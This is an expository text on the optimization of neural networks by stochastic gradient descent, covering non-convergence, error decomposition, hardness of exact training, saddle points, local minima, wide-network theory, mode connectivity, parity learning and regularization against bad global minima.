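In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) tested whether training reaches a point where the gradient is zero. They trained ResNet101, an image-recognition network, on ImageNet for 90 epochs with the standard schedule, which starts the learning rate η at 0.1 and divides it by ten every 30 epochs. At each learning rate, the loss levelled off while the length of the gradient stayed roughly constant and well above zero.

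They then checked several possible explanations. Constant learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 gave the same result, and so did a run of 300 epochs at 0.01. A small version of Transformer-XL, a language model, showed the effect even more clearly. Sampling error did not explain the result either. An estimate from a finite sample tends to overstate the length of the gradient. On ImageNet the estimate fell from 2.68 with the smallest sample to 0.70 with about 160,000 images, but by then it had almost stopped changing.

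The noise floor explains part of this. On the one-weight loss, the average squared slope is ηhσ²/(2 − ηh), which is 0.21 at η = 0.1 and 0.10 at η = 0.05, so a constant learning rate never brings the gradient to zero. On ImageNet, however, Zhang, Li and colleagues found that smaller learning rates gave larger gradients, noise and sharpness, whereas the formula implies that the gradient should shrink. The formula treats h and σ² as constants, but in a real network both depend on the weights, and therefore on the learning rate used to reach them. This effect is related to training at the edge of stability.

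The gradient did go to zero on CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of images that the network could fit, as it should when the noise vanishes along with the errors. Whether a run ends near a stationary point therefore seems to depend largely on whether the network can fit its training data.

The loss can settle while the weights keep moving if the distribution of the weights over time stops changing. On the one-weight loss with bell-shaped noise, the weight ends up following a bell curve around the minimum. Each step moves the weight but leaves the curve unchanged, so the average loss stays the same. For networks trained with a penalty on large weights, starting from small enough weights, the change in loss per step, averaged over n steps, provably shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This result puts no limit on how high the loss is when it settles. Once a run has settled like this away from stationary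 points, a sufficiently small learning rate lowers the loss on the next step, which fits the usual experience with learning rate decay.

Some losses have no suitable stationary point to reach. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) considers networks that divide their final activation vector by its length and are trained with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Shrinking the weights that feed into this division lowers the penalty without changing the predictions, so the slope in that direction is never zero. Practical networks add a tiny constant to the divisor, which creates stationary points, but the loss curves so sharply around them that gradient descent with an ordinary learning rate cannot settle there.

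In other cases, no finite weights minimize the loss. A one-weight classifier with the loss ln(1 + e^(−w)) can always lower its loss by increasing w. The loss falls from 0.0067 at w = 5 to 0.000045 at w = 10, and the gradient shrinks too. *SAD Neural Networks* (2025) points out that most convergence proofs nevertheless assume or imply that the weights stay within a bounded region.

The weights can also travel a long way after the loss levels off. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, found evidence of large movements through flat regions, as distinct from jitter around a point. The trained network may still be reliable. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) argues that even when the weights do not settle, quantities computed from the network's outputs can settle into a stable distribution, whatever the starting point.

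### Three sources of error

All of this would be bad news if the aim were an exact minimum of the training loss. The aim is low expected loss, and for that an exact minimum can be a waste of computation. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, made the argument by adding approximate optimization to the usual analysis of learning. Write R* for the lowest expected loss that any function could achieve, R_net for the lowest that this network could achieve with any weights, and ŵ for the weights that exactly minimize the training loss. If the optimizer returns w, then

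R(w) − R* = (R_net − R*) + (R(ŵ) − R_net) + (R(w) − R(ŵ))

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from the limits of the network. The second is the estimation error, which comes from training on a finite sample. The third is the optimization error, which comes from stopping short of the exact minimum. A larger network usually lowers the approximation error but may raise the estimation error. More data lowers the estimation error, and more computation per example lowers the optimization error.

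Bottou and Bousquet distinguish small-scale problems, which are limited by the number of examples, from large-scale problems, which are limited by computing time. In a small-scale problem, it makes sense to keep training until the optimization error is negligible. In a large-scale problem, every pass over old examples takes time that could have gone to new ones.

The one-weight loss shows how this can turn out. Let each example be a number y drawn from a source with variance 4, and let the loss be ½(w − y)². The curvature is 1 and the noise variance is 4, as before, and the best weight is the mean of the source. The approximation error is zero. Give each method η = 0.1, a starting point 10 away from the mean and a budget of one million gradient computations. Full-batch gradient descent uses its budget on 100 steps over 10,000 examples, and SGD makes one pass over a million examples. The average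 errors, in millionths, are:

| Method | Estimation error | Optimization error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch, 10,000 examples | 200 | less than 0.1 | 200 |
| SGD, averaging the second half of the run | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| SGD, last weight only | 2 | about 105,000 | about 105,000 |

Full-batch gradient descent finds almost the exact minimum of the training loss on its 10,000 examples, but that minimum differs from the minimum of the expected loss because the sample is small. SGD with averaging only approximately minimizes the training loss on its million examples, but its total error is 50 times smaller. SGD without averaging or learning-rate decay has a far larger error than either, because gradient noise keeps it from getting closer to the minimum. An approximate solution is good enough only when its optimization error is about as small as the approximation and estimation errors.

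In this example, gradient descent with η = 1 could also have reached the minimum in a single step, and then it could have used all million examples. The comparison is more realistic for a loss whose curvature differs widely between directions, because no learning rate reaches the minimum in one step and full-batch gradient descent needs many steps.

The optimization error can be negative, unlike the approximation and estimation errors. Suppose every input to the two-weight network is x = 1 and the source's answers average 1.2. The training loss is lowest at ab = 1, which has an estimation error of ½(0.2)² = 0.02. If SGD stops at ab = 1.1, the expected loss is 0.005 above the best possible, so the optimization error is 0.005 − 0.02 = −0.015. Early stopping, which ends training before the training loss reaches its minimum, can help for the same reason.

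## Why the search is local, and why it still reaches low training loss

Each step of SGD uses only the slope at the current weights. For tiny networks, there are methods that can compare distant regions of the weight space and avoid the poor ones, but there are strong reasons to believe that no fast method can do this for every network and training set. Large networks still tend to reach low training loss from a random start, largely because of their size.

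### Exact training is hard even for tiny networks

A problem belongs to the class P if some algorithm solves it quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It belongs to NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a quick algorithm for it would give a quick algorithm for every problem in NP. An NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP. Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, in which case NP-hard problems have no quick general algorithm. The question was still open in November 2026 (Fortnow, 2026, *Another Step Towards Optiland*).

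In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied a network with n inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron gives one of two outputs, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make this network classify every training example correctly.

The proof turns another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into training data. The task is to divide some items into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely into one group. For example, with three items and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the training set has a negative example for each item, at (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). It has positive examples at the origin and at one point for each subset, (1,1,0) and (0,1,1). Each of the two hidden neurons divides the space with a plane. To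 fit the data, the planes together must cut off every negative example from the origin without cutting off any positive one.

The items whose examples the first plane cuts off form one group, and the remaining items form the other. If items 1 and 2 were both in the first group, the first plane's weights for inputs 1 and 2 would each be below some negative threshold −t. Their sum would be too, so the plane would also cut off the positive example (1,1,0). The same holds for the second plane, so any weights that fit the data split every subset between the two groups. Here items 1 and 3 can go in one group and item 2 in the other. Blum and Rivest added six more examples to rule out other ways for the output neuron to combine the planes.

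A different network can make the same data easy to fit. Blum and Rivest also considered a three-neuron network whose output neuron responds when exactly one of the two hidden neurons does, and training that network is NP-complete too. But a single neuron that receives the inputs and the products of all pairs of inputs can fit any data that the three-neuron network can, and linear programming finds the single neuron's weights quickly.

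Modern networks mostly use ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z). Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that training one hidden layer of them is NP-hard even when each input is just two numbers and the only question is whether the network can fit the data exactly. They construct a training set that a network can fit only if its output, graphed over the plane of inputs, consists of long straight ridges, each built from four neurons. Each ridge can run in only two or three directions, and the choice of directions encodes the answer to a logic puzzle. A puzzle with three conditions on five true-or-false variables becomes 279 training examples for a network with 32 hidden neurons.

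The theorem also rules out fast algorithms that always get within some fixed factor of the lowest error, because the target error is zero and any multiple of zero is zero. Froese and Hertrich left open whether it is hard to get within a fixed amount of the lowest error, which is closer to what people need in practice.

The theorem applies only to networks that are small compared with their training sets. A network with at least as many ReLU neurons as examples can fit any data exactly, unless the same input appears with two different answers. Froese and Hertrich also cite Pilanci and Ergen, who turned the training of very wide two-layer networks, with a penalty on large weights, into a convex problem. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest adequate network is still hard, even for a single input.

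A second output makes exact training harder, on the usual assumptions. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that deciding whether a network with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer can fit its data is equivalent to deciding whether a polynomial in many variables, with integer coefficients, has a real root. Problems of this kind make up the class ∃ℝ (the existential theory of the reals), which contains NP and which most theorists believe is larger.

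Some training sets made only of whole numbers require irrational weights. As a simple illustration, suppose a and b in the two-weight network had to be equal and their product had to be 2. Each weight would have to be √2, which has no finite decimal expansion. No algorithm that works with rounded numbers can find such an optimum exactly, though rounding usually does little harm and people accept small errors anyway. Bertschinger and colleagues add that ∃ℝ-complete problems lack the well-developed general solvers available for NP-complete ones. Gradient descent often finds good solutions to ∃ℝ-complete problems, but usually without any guarantee about running time or solution quality.

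### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis was holding up

If P ≠ NP, the NP-hardness results rule out polynomial-time algorithms for exact training. Other theorems give specific lower bounds on its running time, but they need stronger assumptions, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH is about 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each on three variables. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0.

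Froese and Hertrich studied exact training of a network with four ReLU neurons and d inputs on n examples. Assuming the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), they concluded that the running time of any exact algorithm must grow at least as fast as n to a power proportional to d. The best exact algorithm they knew of takes on the order of 2^k·n^(dk) steps for k neurons, which is about 10^121 steps for four neurons, ten inputs and 1,000 examples.

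In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with another, found by an internal Claude model. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow writes that the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is of order n·log log n/√(log n), which eventually falls below cn for every constant c > 0. He adds that the consequences theorists drew from ETH may still be true. The lower bound for four neurons has therefore lost its support, but nobody has found a faster training algorithm that contradicts it.

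The two-input theorem does not depend on ETH, so it holds even if ETH is false. Froese and Hertrich also proved a weaker result for four neurons. They showed that the problem is W[1]-hard, which makes it unlikely that any algorithm solves it in f(d)·n^c steps with a fixed power c. This conclusion rests on an assumption that ETH implies but that could hold without ETH.

The new 3-SAT algorithm also doesn't help train networks. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

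All of these theorems concern the worst case, where the data are built to encode a hard problem and the network has too few neurons to fit them easily. They explain why nobody expects a fast algorithm that finds a provably optimal solution for every network. Whether SGD gets stuck on ordinary data depends on the shape of the loss, including its saddle points.

### Leaving a saddle point

The two-weight network has a saddle point at a = b = 0. Suppose training starts next to it, at a = b = 0.01, with η = 0.1 and full batches. The two weights stay equal, and if s is their common value, a step gives

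s ← s(1 + η(1 − s²))

While s is small, it grows by almost 10% per step. After 24 steps the weights are nearly ten times larger, but the loss has only fallen from 0.625 to 0.615, so the loss curve looks flat. The loss then falls faster, and after 60 steps it is 0.127, close to the minimum of 0.125.

For other starting points near the saddle, it helps to follow the average u = (a + b)/2 and half the difference v = (a − b)/2. There ab is negligible, and each step gives

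u ← (1 + η)u and v ← (1 − η)v

So u grows by 10% per step and v shrinks by 10%. The growth comes from the Hessian's negative eigenvalue, −1, whose eigenvector points along the line a = b.

A start at (0.01, −0.01) has u = 0, and u stays at 0. The weights slide along the line a = −b toward the saddle, and after 50 steps they are about 0.00005 and −0.00005. SGD's noise can't push them off this line. The gradient on an example with answer y is (ab − y)·(b, a), and when a = −b the vector (b, a) points along the line, so the choice of example only makes the step a little longer or shorter. A start at (0.01, −0.0099) escapes because u starts slightly above 0, at 0.00005, but u takes about 80 steps to reach 0.1 instead of about 25.

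The theorems on saddle points avoid this trap in one of two ways. Lee and colleagues proved in 2016 that gradient descent with a random start and a small enough step size has zero probability of converging to a strict saddle, which is a saddle point with at least one direction of negative curvature. In the two-weight network, the starting points that lead to the saddle form a line, which has no area, so a random start has zero probability of landing on it.

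Ge and colleagues (2015) added noise in every direction to SGD and proved that it comes close to a local minimum in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the number of weights. Jin and colleagues (2017) needed to add a small random push only when the gradient was small. Their method comes close to a local minimum in about as many steps as plain gradient descent takes to find a small gradient, apart from factors logarithmic in the number of weights.

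Noise also speeds up escape from saddle points. Lee and colleagues' result does not bound how long an escape can take, and Du and colleagues showed in 2017 that gradient descent without added noise can need exponentially many steps to get past a series of saddles.

Deeper networks can have saddles that are not strict. If we add a third weight c to the two-weight network, so that the prediction is abc, all second derivatives at the origin are zero. When all three weights equal s, they grow near the origin by a fraction of about ηs per step instead of η. Starting from 0.01, the weights grow by only 0.1% per step at first and take about 900 steps to reach 0.1. Good initial values matter partly because they keep the weights away from such points.

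### Bad local minima

Even if SGD escapes every saddle, it can still get stuck in a poor local minimum. The two-weight network has no poor local minima, but ReLU networks do. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative, and it still outputs zero after a small change to its weights. If every hidden neuron is inactive on some example, the gradient on that example is zero even if the prediction is wrong.

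*SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues, 2017) showed how much this depends on width. The researchers used the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·h), which is zero when the prediction h has the same sign as the answer y = ±1 and an absolute value of at least 1. Their network had k hidden neurons with a fixed output weight of +1 and k with −1, and SGD trained only the first layer. They proved that, with ReLU neurons, the training loss has a local minimum with a value above ½ for every finite training set that a linear boundary can separate.

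They then worked out how often SGD ends up in such a place on a simple training set. In each of its d examples, a different input is 1 and the rest are 0, and the correct output is always +1. SGD can fit example j if at least one of the k positive neurons is active on it at the start, because SGD then raises that neuron's output until the loss on the example is zero. If none is active, SGD can never fit the example. Each neuron is active with probability ½, so this happens to a given example with probability 2^(−k). With d = 1,000 and k = 8, the chance that SGD can never fit at least one example is 98%. With k = 16, it is below 2%.

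Even the narrower network has 16,000 trainable weights for 1,000 examples, so having more weights than examples does not guarantee success. The extra neurons in the wider network make it likely that every example activates at least one neuron, which lets training learn from that example.

Replacing the ReLU with a leaky ReLU removes the problem, because its small positive slope for negative inputs keeps the neuron from going inactive. For data that a linear boundary can separate, Brutzkus and colleagues proved that every stationary point of such a network is a global minimum, and that SGD reaches one after a limited number of updates, however wide the network is. Each update moves the weights toward a known solution by at least a fixed amount, so the movement in that direction after t updates grows at least in proportion to t. The length of the weight vector grows at most in proportion to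 √t. A vector's component in one direction cannot be longer than the vector itself, so the updates must stop. On images of handwritten 3s and 5s, networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden neurons all reached a global minimum. This is an easy test of the search, because a single neuron can also separate such data.

Safran and Shamir (2018) found poor local minima in a setting that looks much easier. The inputs followed a bell curve in every direction, and the target outputs came from a ReLU network of the same size as the one being trained, so a perfect solution existed. The paper gives a computer-assisted proof that these minima exist for networks with 6 to 20 neurons. In its experiments, gradient descent often ended in one, and did so more often as the two networks grew together. These failures were much rarer when the trained network had a few more neurons than the one that produced the targets.

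### Why very wide networks can fit their data

The most general proofs that gradient descent reaches zero training loss are about networks so wide that no weight has to move far. Widen the two-weight network to m hidden neurons and let its prediction at x = 1 be

h = (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ

with every weight drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The slope of h with respect to aᵢ is bᵢ/√m, and the slope with respect to bᵢ is aᵢ/√m. The squares of all these slopes add up to about 2. A gradient step therefore multiplies the error h − 1 by about 1 − 2η, which is 0.8 at η = 0.1.

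In general this factor would change as the weights moved, but here the weights barely have to move. Thousands of small changes add up, so raising h by 1 requires each aᵢ to change by only about 0.5·bᵢ/√m, which is half a percent of bᵢ for m = 10,000. The slopes also change by only about half a percent, so each step keeps multiplying the error by about 0.8 until it is almost gone.

With n different training inputs, the errors form a list r, and a step with a squared-error loss changes it to approximately

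r ← (I − ηK/n)r

where I is the identity matrix. The entry of K for examples i and j is the sum, over all weights, of the slope of the prediction on i times the slope of the prediction on j. If every eigenvalue of K is positive and η is small enough, all the errors shrink toward zero. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler studied this matrix in 2018 and named it the neural tangent kernel. In the same year Du and colleagues proved that full-batch gradient descent on a wide two-layer ReLU network reaches zero training loss at a steady rate, as long as no two inputs are parallel.

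These proofs assume unrealistic networks. Du and colleagues required a width that grows as the sixth power of the number of training examples, which is about 3 × 10³⁶ neurons for the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet. Later proofs lowered the power, but many still depend on weights that hardly move, so the hidden neurons compute almost the same thing after training as at random initialization. In practical networks, what the hidden neurons compute changes a great deal. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach found that image networks trained so that their weights hardly moved did worse on test images. So the proofs show that great width is sufficient for zero training loss and identify a mechanism, but practical networks probably reach low loss partly by other means.

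### Low-loss paths between solutions

Width also changes how the solutions are arranged. In the two-weight network, the global minima at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on different branches of the curve ab = 1. Any path between them must cross an axis, where ab = 0 and the loss is 0.625.

Adding a second hidden neuron removes this barrier. The prediction is now a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. Suppose the first neuron's weights start at (1, 1) and the second's at (0, 0). As t goes from 0 to 1, the first pair shrinks as (√(1−t), √(1−t)) and the second grows as (√t, √t). The products are 1 − t and t, so the prediction stays at 1. The first neuron's weights are then zero, and as t goes from 0 to 1 again, they can move along (−√t, −√t) while the second pair shrinks back to zero as (√(1−t), √(1−t)). The path ends at (−1, −1) and (0, 0), and the loss stays at 1/8 throughout.

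In 2018, Draxler et al. and Garipov et al. found similar behavior in real networks. They trained networks from different random starts and found curved paths connecting the trained networks, with low loss all along each path. This property is called mode connectivity. It suggests that the low-loss region in a large network is connected rather than split into separate valleys, although both groups searched only between pairs of solutions that SGD had already found.

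The loss usually rises along the straight line between the weights of two networks trained from different random starts, but it can stay low if the networks share the early part of their training. Frankle and colleagues (2020) trained one network for a while, copied it, and finished training each copy with the examples in a different random order. If the shared phase was long enough, the loss stayed low on the line between the finished copies, and this phase did not have to be a large part of training. The broad region where a run will end therefore seems to be settled fairly early, with later noise affecting only where in that region it ends. This is also why averaging the weights of several networks is safe when they share enough early training.

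SGD usually stays near the solution it reaches, even if low-loss paths lead away from it. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) explains why. Suppose the loss forms a valley, ½g(y)x², where y is the position along the floor and g(y) is the steepness of the walls. The loss is zero everywhere on the floor, so without noise nothing moves the weights along it. Noise keeps x away from zero, which gives the loss a slope of ½g′(y)x² along y. The weights therefore drift toward smaller g, where the walls are less steep, and this keeps them near a solution if the walls get steeper along the paths leading away from it. The drift is stronger with a larger learning rate or a smaller minibatch, because both let noise move the weights farther up the walls.

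Di Carlo and colleagues tested whether real valleys have this shape by training several image networks on CIFAR-10 and connecting them in pairs. They used a method from Draxler and colleagues that places points along the straight line between two networks, treats them as joined by springs, and moves them toward lower loss at right angles to the path. The loss along the finished paths was often lower than at the ends, but the sharpness rose steeply toward the middle.

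They then put networks partway along a path and ran SGD, returning the weights to the nearest part of the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted back toward its ends, even along a stretch where this raised the loss. They drifted faster with smaller minibatches and larger learning rates, as the explanation predicts, and Adam and momentum responded more strongly than plain SGD.

The experiment is good evidence that the push exists, but weaker evidence that it confines ordinary training, because SGD left the path and wandered off in other directions when it wasn't regularly returned to it. The method for finding paths may also favour some kinds over others, but Di Carlo and colleagues got a similar result for straight paths when they repeated the copying experiment of Frankle and colleagues. As the shared phase grew longer, the barrier in the loss disappeared first, while the bump in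 sharpness persisted.

### Parities: a signal too weak to follow

The slope can also give almost no guidance, as when the target is a parity function. Its d inputs are each randomly +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the inputs in a secret subset. The answer is therefore −1 if an odd number of the inputs in that subset are −1. If the subset is inputs 1 and 3, the answer for (1, −1, −1) is −1.

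There are 2^d possible subsets, and the gradient has to reveal which one is right. With half the squared error as the loss, the part of the expected gradient that depends on the secret subset S is −E[χ_S(x)·∇h(x)], where χ_S(x) is the right answer for input x. For a single weight, write g(x) for the slope of the prediction. Different parities are uncorrelated with each other, and together they can represent any function of the inputs, so

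Σ_S (E[χ_S(x)·g(x)])² = E[g(x)²]

where the sum runs over all 2^d subsets. The total is fixed, so the average subset gets a share of only E[g²]/2^d. With 30 inputs, the informative part of the gradient is typically about 1/33,000 of the size of g. Gradient noise falls as 1/√B, so a minibatch would need about a billion examples before this part stood out from the noise.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks on random parities and found that learning slowed quickly as the number of inputs, d, grew. At about 30 inputs, the network did no better than guessing. Yet Gaussian elimination solves the same problem easily. If we write the inputs and answers as 0s and 1s, each example becomes a linear equation in 30 unknowns, with arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. About 40 examples are almost always enough to find the subset.

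SGD can learn parities over a few inputs because there are far fewer candidates. For example, 30 inputs have only 4,060 subsets of three. A wide enough network can fit any consistent data, so it could also fit a fixed training set labeled by a large parity. Its training loss would then be close to zero, but its answers on new inputs would be little better than guesses.

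## When the exact optimum of the training loss is the wrong answer

Large parities are hard for SGD to learn, so a network that fits the training data exactly but does no better than chance on new inputs may fail only because the task is difficult. But exact optima can also be bad when the loss is convex and so has no saddles or poor local minima.

### A weight that no training example tests

Take d weights whose squares add up to at most 1. Each example z is a list of d random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the loss is

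ℓ(w; z) = ½ Σᵢ z(i)w(i)²

A nonzero weight increases the loss when its matching bit is 1 and has no effect when the bit is 0. The expected loss is ¼ Σᵢ w(i)², so it is lowest when every weight is zero.

With n randomly drawn training examples and d = 2ⁿ weights, a given weight has a bit of 0 in every example with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The probability that no weight does is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ), which is just under 1/e, or about 0.37. So with probability at least 0.63, some weight has a bit of 0 in every example. Setting that weight to 1 and all the others to 0 gives a training loss of exactly zero but an expected loss of ¼. With 10 examples, this takes 1,024 weights.

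*Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) introduced the example with a slightly different loss, for which the bad optimum has an expected loss of ½. The squared form comes from *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026). No real network has 2ⁿ weights for n examples, but exact minimization can fail with fewer. Feldman proved in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that on some convex problems exact minimization needs a number of examples proportional to the number of weights, while the number other methods need does not depend on how many weights there are.

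What SGD does here depends on where it starts. A step on example z changes each weight to

w(i) ← (1 − ηz(i))w(i)

If all the weights start at zero, they stay there, and SGD returns the best solution. Otherwise, every tested weight shrinks toward zero, but the untested weight never changes, because its gradient is zero on every training example. If the untested weight starts at 1, it is still 1 after a million steps. Starting all 1,024 weights at 1/32 gives the same sum of squares but does much less harm, since the untested weight then adds only about 0.0002 to the expected loss. Plain SGD can correct only errors that raise the loss on some training example, and it leaves the rest of the solution as it started.

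Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also built a version in which the bad optimum is the only one. They used infinitely many weights and added a very weak pull of each weight toward 1. The pull hardly affects weights that the examples test, but it is the only force on an untested weight, so the exact optimum is far from zero. The expected loss there is at least ½, compared with at most 0.01 when every weight is zero. Any optimizer that fully minimizes this training loss reaches the bad solution, wherever it starts.

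They then proved that adding a penalty ½λ‖w‖² to the training loss fixes the problem for every convex loss with bounded slope, if the weights are also bounded. If λ shrinks as 1/√n, so does the excess expected loss of the exact optimum. In the example with random bits, the penalty multiplies the untested weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, a weight that starts at 1 falls below 0.01 after about 4,600 steps.

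SGD does not always need the penalty. Schliserman and colleagues note that full-batch gradient descent and SGD generalize optimally on convex losses whose slope changes gradually. For convex losses with kinks, *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) proves that one pass over n examples with a step size of about 1/√n gives the best possible rate, but a second pass can raise the excess loss to a constant that more data does not reduce. From the second pass on, the worst-case excess loss after T steps with step size η is on the order of 1/(ηT) + η√T. For a million examples and η = 0.001, ignoring constant factors, this is about 1.4 after two passes, while the guarantee after one pass is 0.001.

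### Networks that fit random labels

Neural networks also have exact optima that are useless on new inputs, and SGD finds them easily. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the label of every CIFAR-10 training image with a random one of the ten classes, then trained standard networks with the same settings they used for the true labels. A small Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights for 50,000 images, reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels but only 9.8% test accuracy, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network reached 100% training accuracy and 85.8% test accuracy.

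Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones. The networks could also fit images made of random pixels. A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes. When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

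They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any answers to n different inputs of d numbers each. Their construction first projects every input onto a line, so that each becomes a single number. It then places one neuron's threshold just before each point and sets the output weights from left to right. Suppose the points are 1, 2 and 3, the answers are 1, 0 and 2, and the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The prediction is

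h(x) = 2·max(0, x − 0.5) − 6·max(0, x − 1.5) + 12·max(0, x − 2.5)

Only the first neuron is active at x = 1, so its output weight has to be 2. The second weight then has to be −6, and the third 12. The function goes through all three points, but at x = 2.5 it gives −2, far outside the range of the answers.

The random-label experiment shows that a network's size and shape, the training images and the algorithm are not enough to explain why it generalizes. A bound on the generalization gap that used only these would be the same for the true labels and the random ones. The gap on random labels is 90 percentage points, so the bound would have to be at least 90 points for the true labels too. An explanation must also take into account the labels or the trained weights.

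Other measurements do distinguish the two kinds of solution. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the inner weight matrices have low rank after training on true labels, so they respond to only a few combinations of their inputs, and much higher rank after training on random labels. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that when separately trained networks memorize the same random labels, their predictions on new images still differ substantially. However, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) reports that although networks generalized worse as they memorized, simple classifiers could generalize better using information kept in the networks' inner layers.

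### Starting from a bad solution

Zhang and Bengio's experiment used random labels, which leave nothing to generalize, so it does not show whether SGD can also end at a bad solution when the labels are correct. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, tested this by starting SGD from a bad initialization. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random subset of the pixels in each copy and gave each copy a random label. They trained a network on these copies until it fitted them or stopped improving, then trained it on the original images with the true labels. For comparison, they trained the same network on the true labels from ordinary random weights.

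The experiments covered four architectures and four image datasets, with minibatches of 128 and a learning rate that fell in steps. Plain SGD nearly always reached 100% training accuracy from both starts, but test accuracy was up to 40 percentage points lower after the bad start. Because the architecture is the same, the network can represent the same functions from either start, so the difference comes from which exact fit to the training data SGD reaches.

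For ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues also tried every combination of three common additions to plain SGD. Data augmentation trains on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images, and a weight penalty discourages large weights. The third is momentum. Training accuracy was 100%, or within 0.01 points of it, in every case. The test accuracies, averaged over five runs, were:

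| Training on the true labels | From random weights | After random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Weight penalty and augmentation | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Plain SGD moved much less from the bad start than from random weights. Liu and colleagues measured the distance between the initial and final weights, divided by the length of the final weight vector. It was 0.95 from random weights and 0.21 from the bad start. A small adjustment was enough to fit the true labels, and after that nothing pushed the weights further. This is the same failure as in the convex example, where an untested weight stays where it began.

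With all three additions, the distance from the bad starting weights to the final weights was 12.4 times the length of the final weights. The starting weights were therefore at least 11 times longer than the final ones, so much of the movement was shrinkage.

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularization matters far more than researchers had thought, because it helps SGD find good solutions as well as choose between solutions that fit. Momentum complicates this conclusion because it almost closed the gap on its own, though it is not a penalty and adds no data. One possible reason is that the usual software leaves out the factor 1 − β in the running average, so with β = 0.9 the steps become up to ten times longer. Liu and colleagues expected that an unusually large learning rate could also free SGD from a bad start, and they deliberately avoided such rates.

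The experiment proves that SGD can end at a bad exact fit of correctly labeled data, but not that this often happens in practice. Training normally starts from small random weights, and plain SGD reached 84.8% from such a start.

### Early stopping, weight decay and data augmentation

Practitioners had ways of avoiding a bad fit long before these experiments. One is early stopping, in which they set aside some examples as validation data and measure the loss on them after each epoch. They stop training when this loss has not improved for some time, and keep the weights from the epoch where it was lowest.

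Early stopping works because training fits some directions much sooner than others. On a quadratic loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in a direction with curvature h by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, 50 steps from zero fit 99.5% of a direction with curvature 1, but only 4.9% of one with curvature 0.01. In linear regression, low curvature means the training inputs vary little in that direction, so noise can easily distort the fit there. Stopping at step 50 leaves most of that noise unfitted. Neural networks often behave similarly. Arpit and colleagues found in 2017 that networks tend to learn simple shared patterns before memorizing individual examples.

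Weight decay is the weight penalty seen as part of the update rule. Its gradient is λw, so each SGD step first shrinks the weights slightly:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηĝ

At the minimum of the penalized loss, the weight along a direction with curvature h is h/(h + λ) times its unpenalized value. With λ = 0.2, this is 83% for curvature 1 and 4.8% for curvature 0.01. In linear regression, stopping after t steps roughly corresponds to a penalty of λ = 1/(ηt), so stopping after 50 steps with η = 0.1 gives a similar result. The match is not exact, because the penalty also noticeably shrinks the weight along the well-determined direction.

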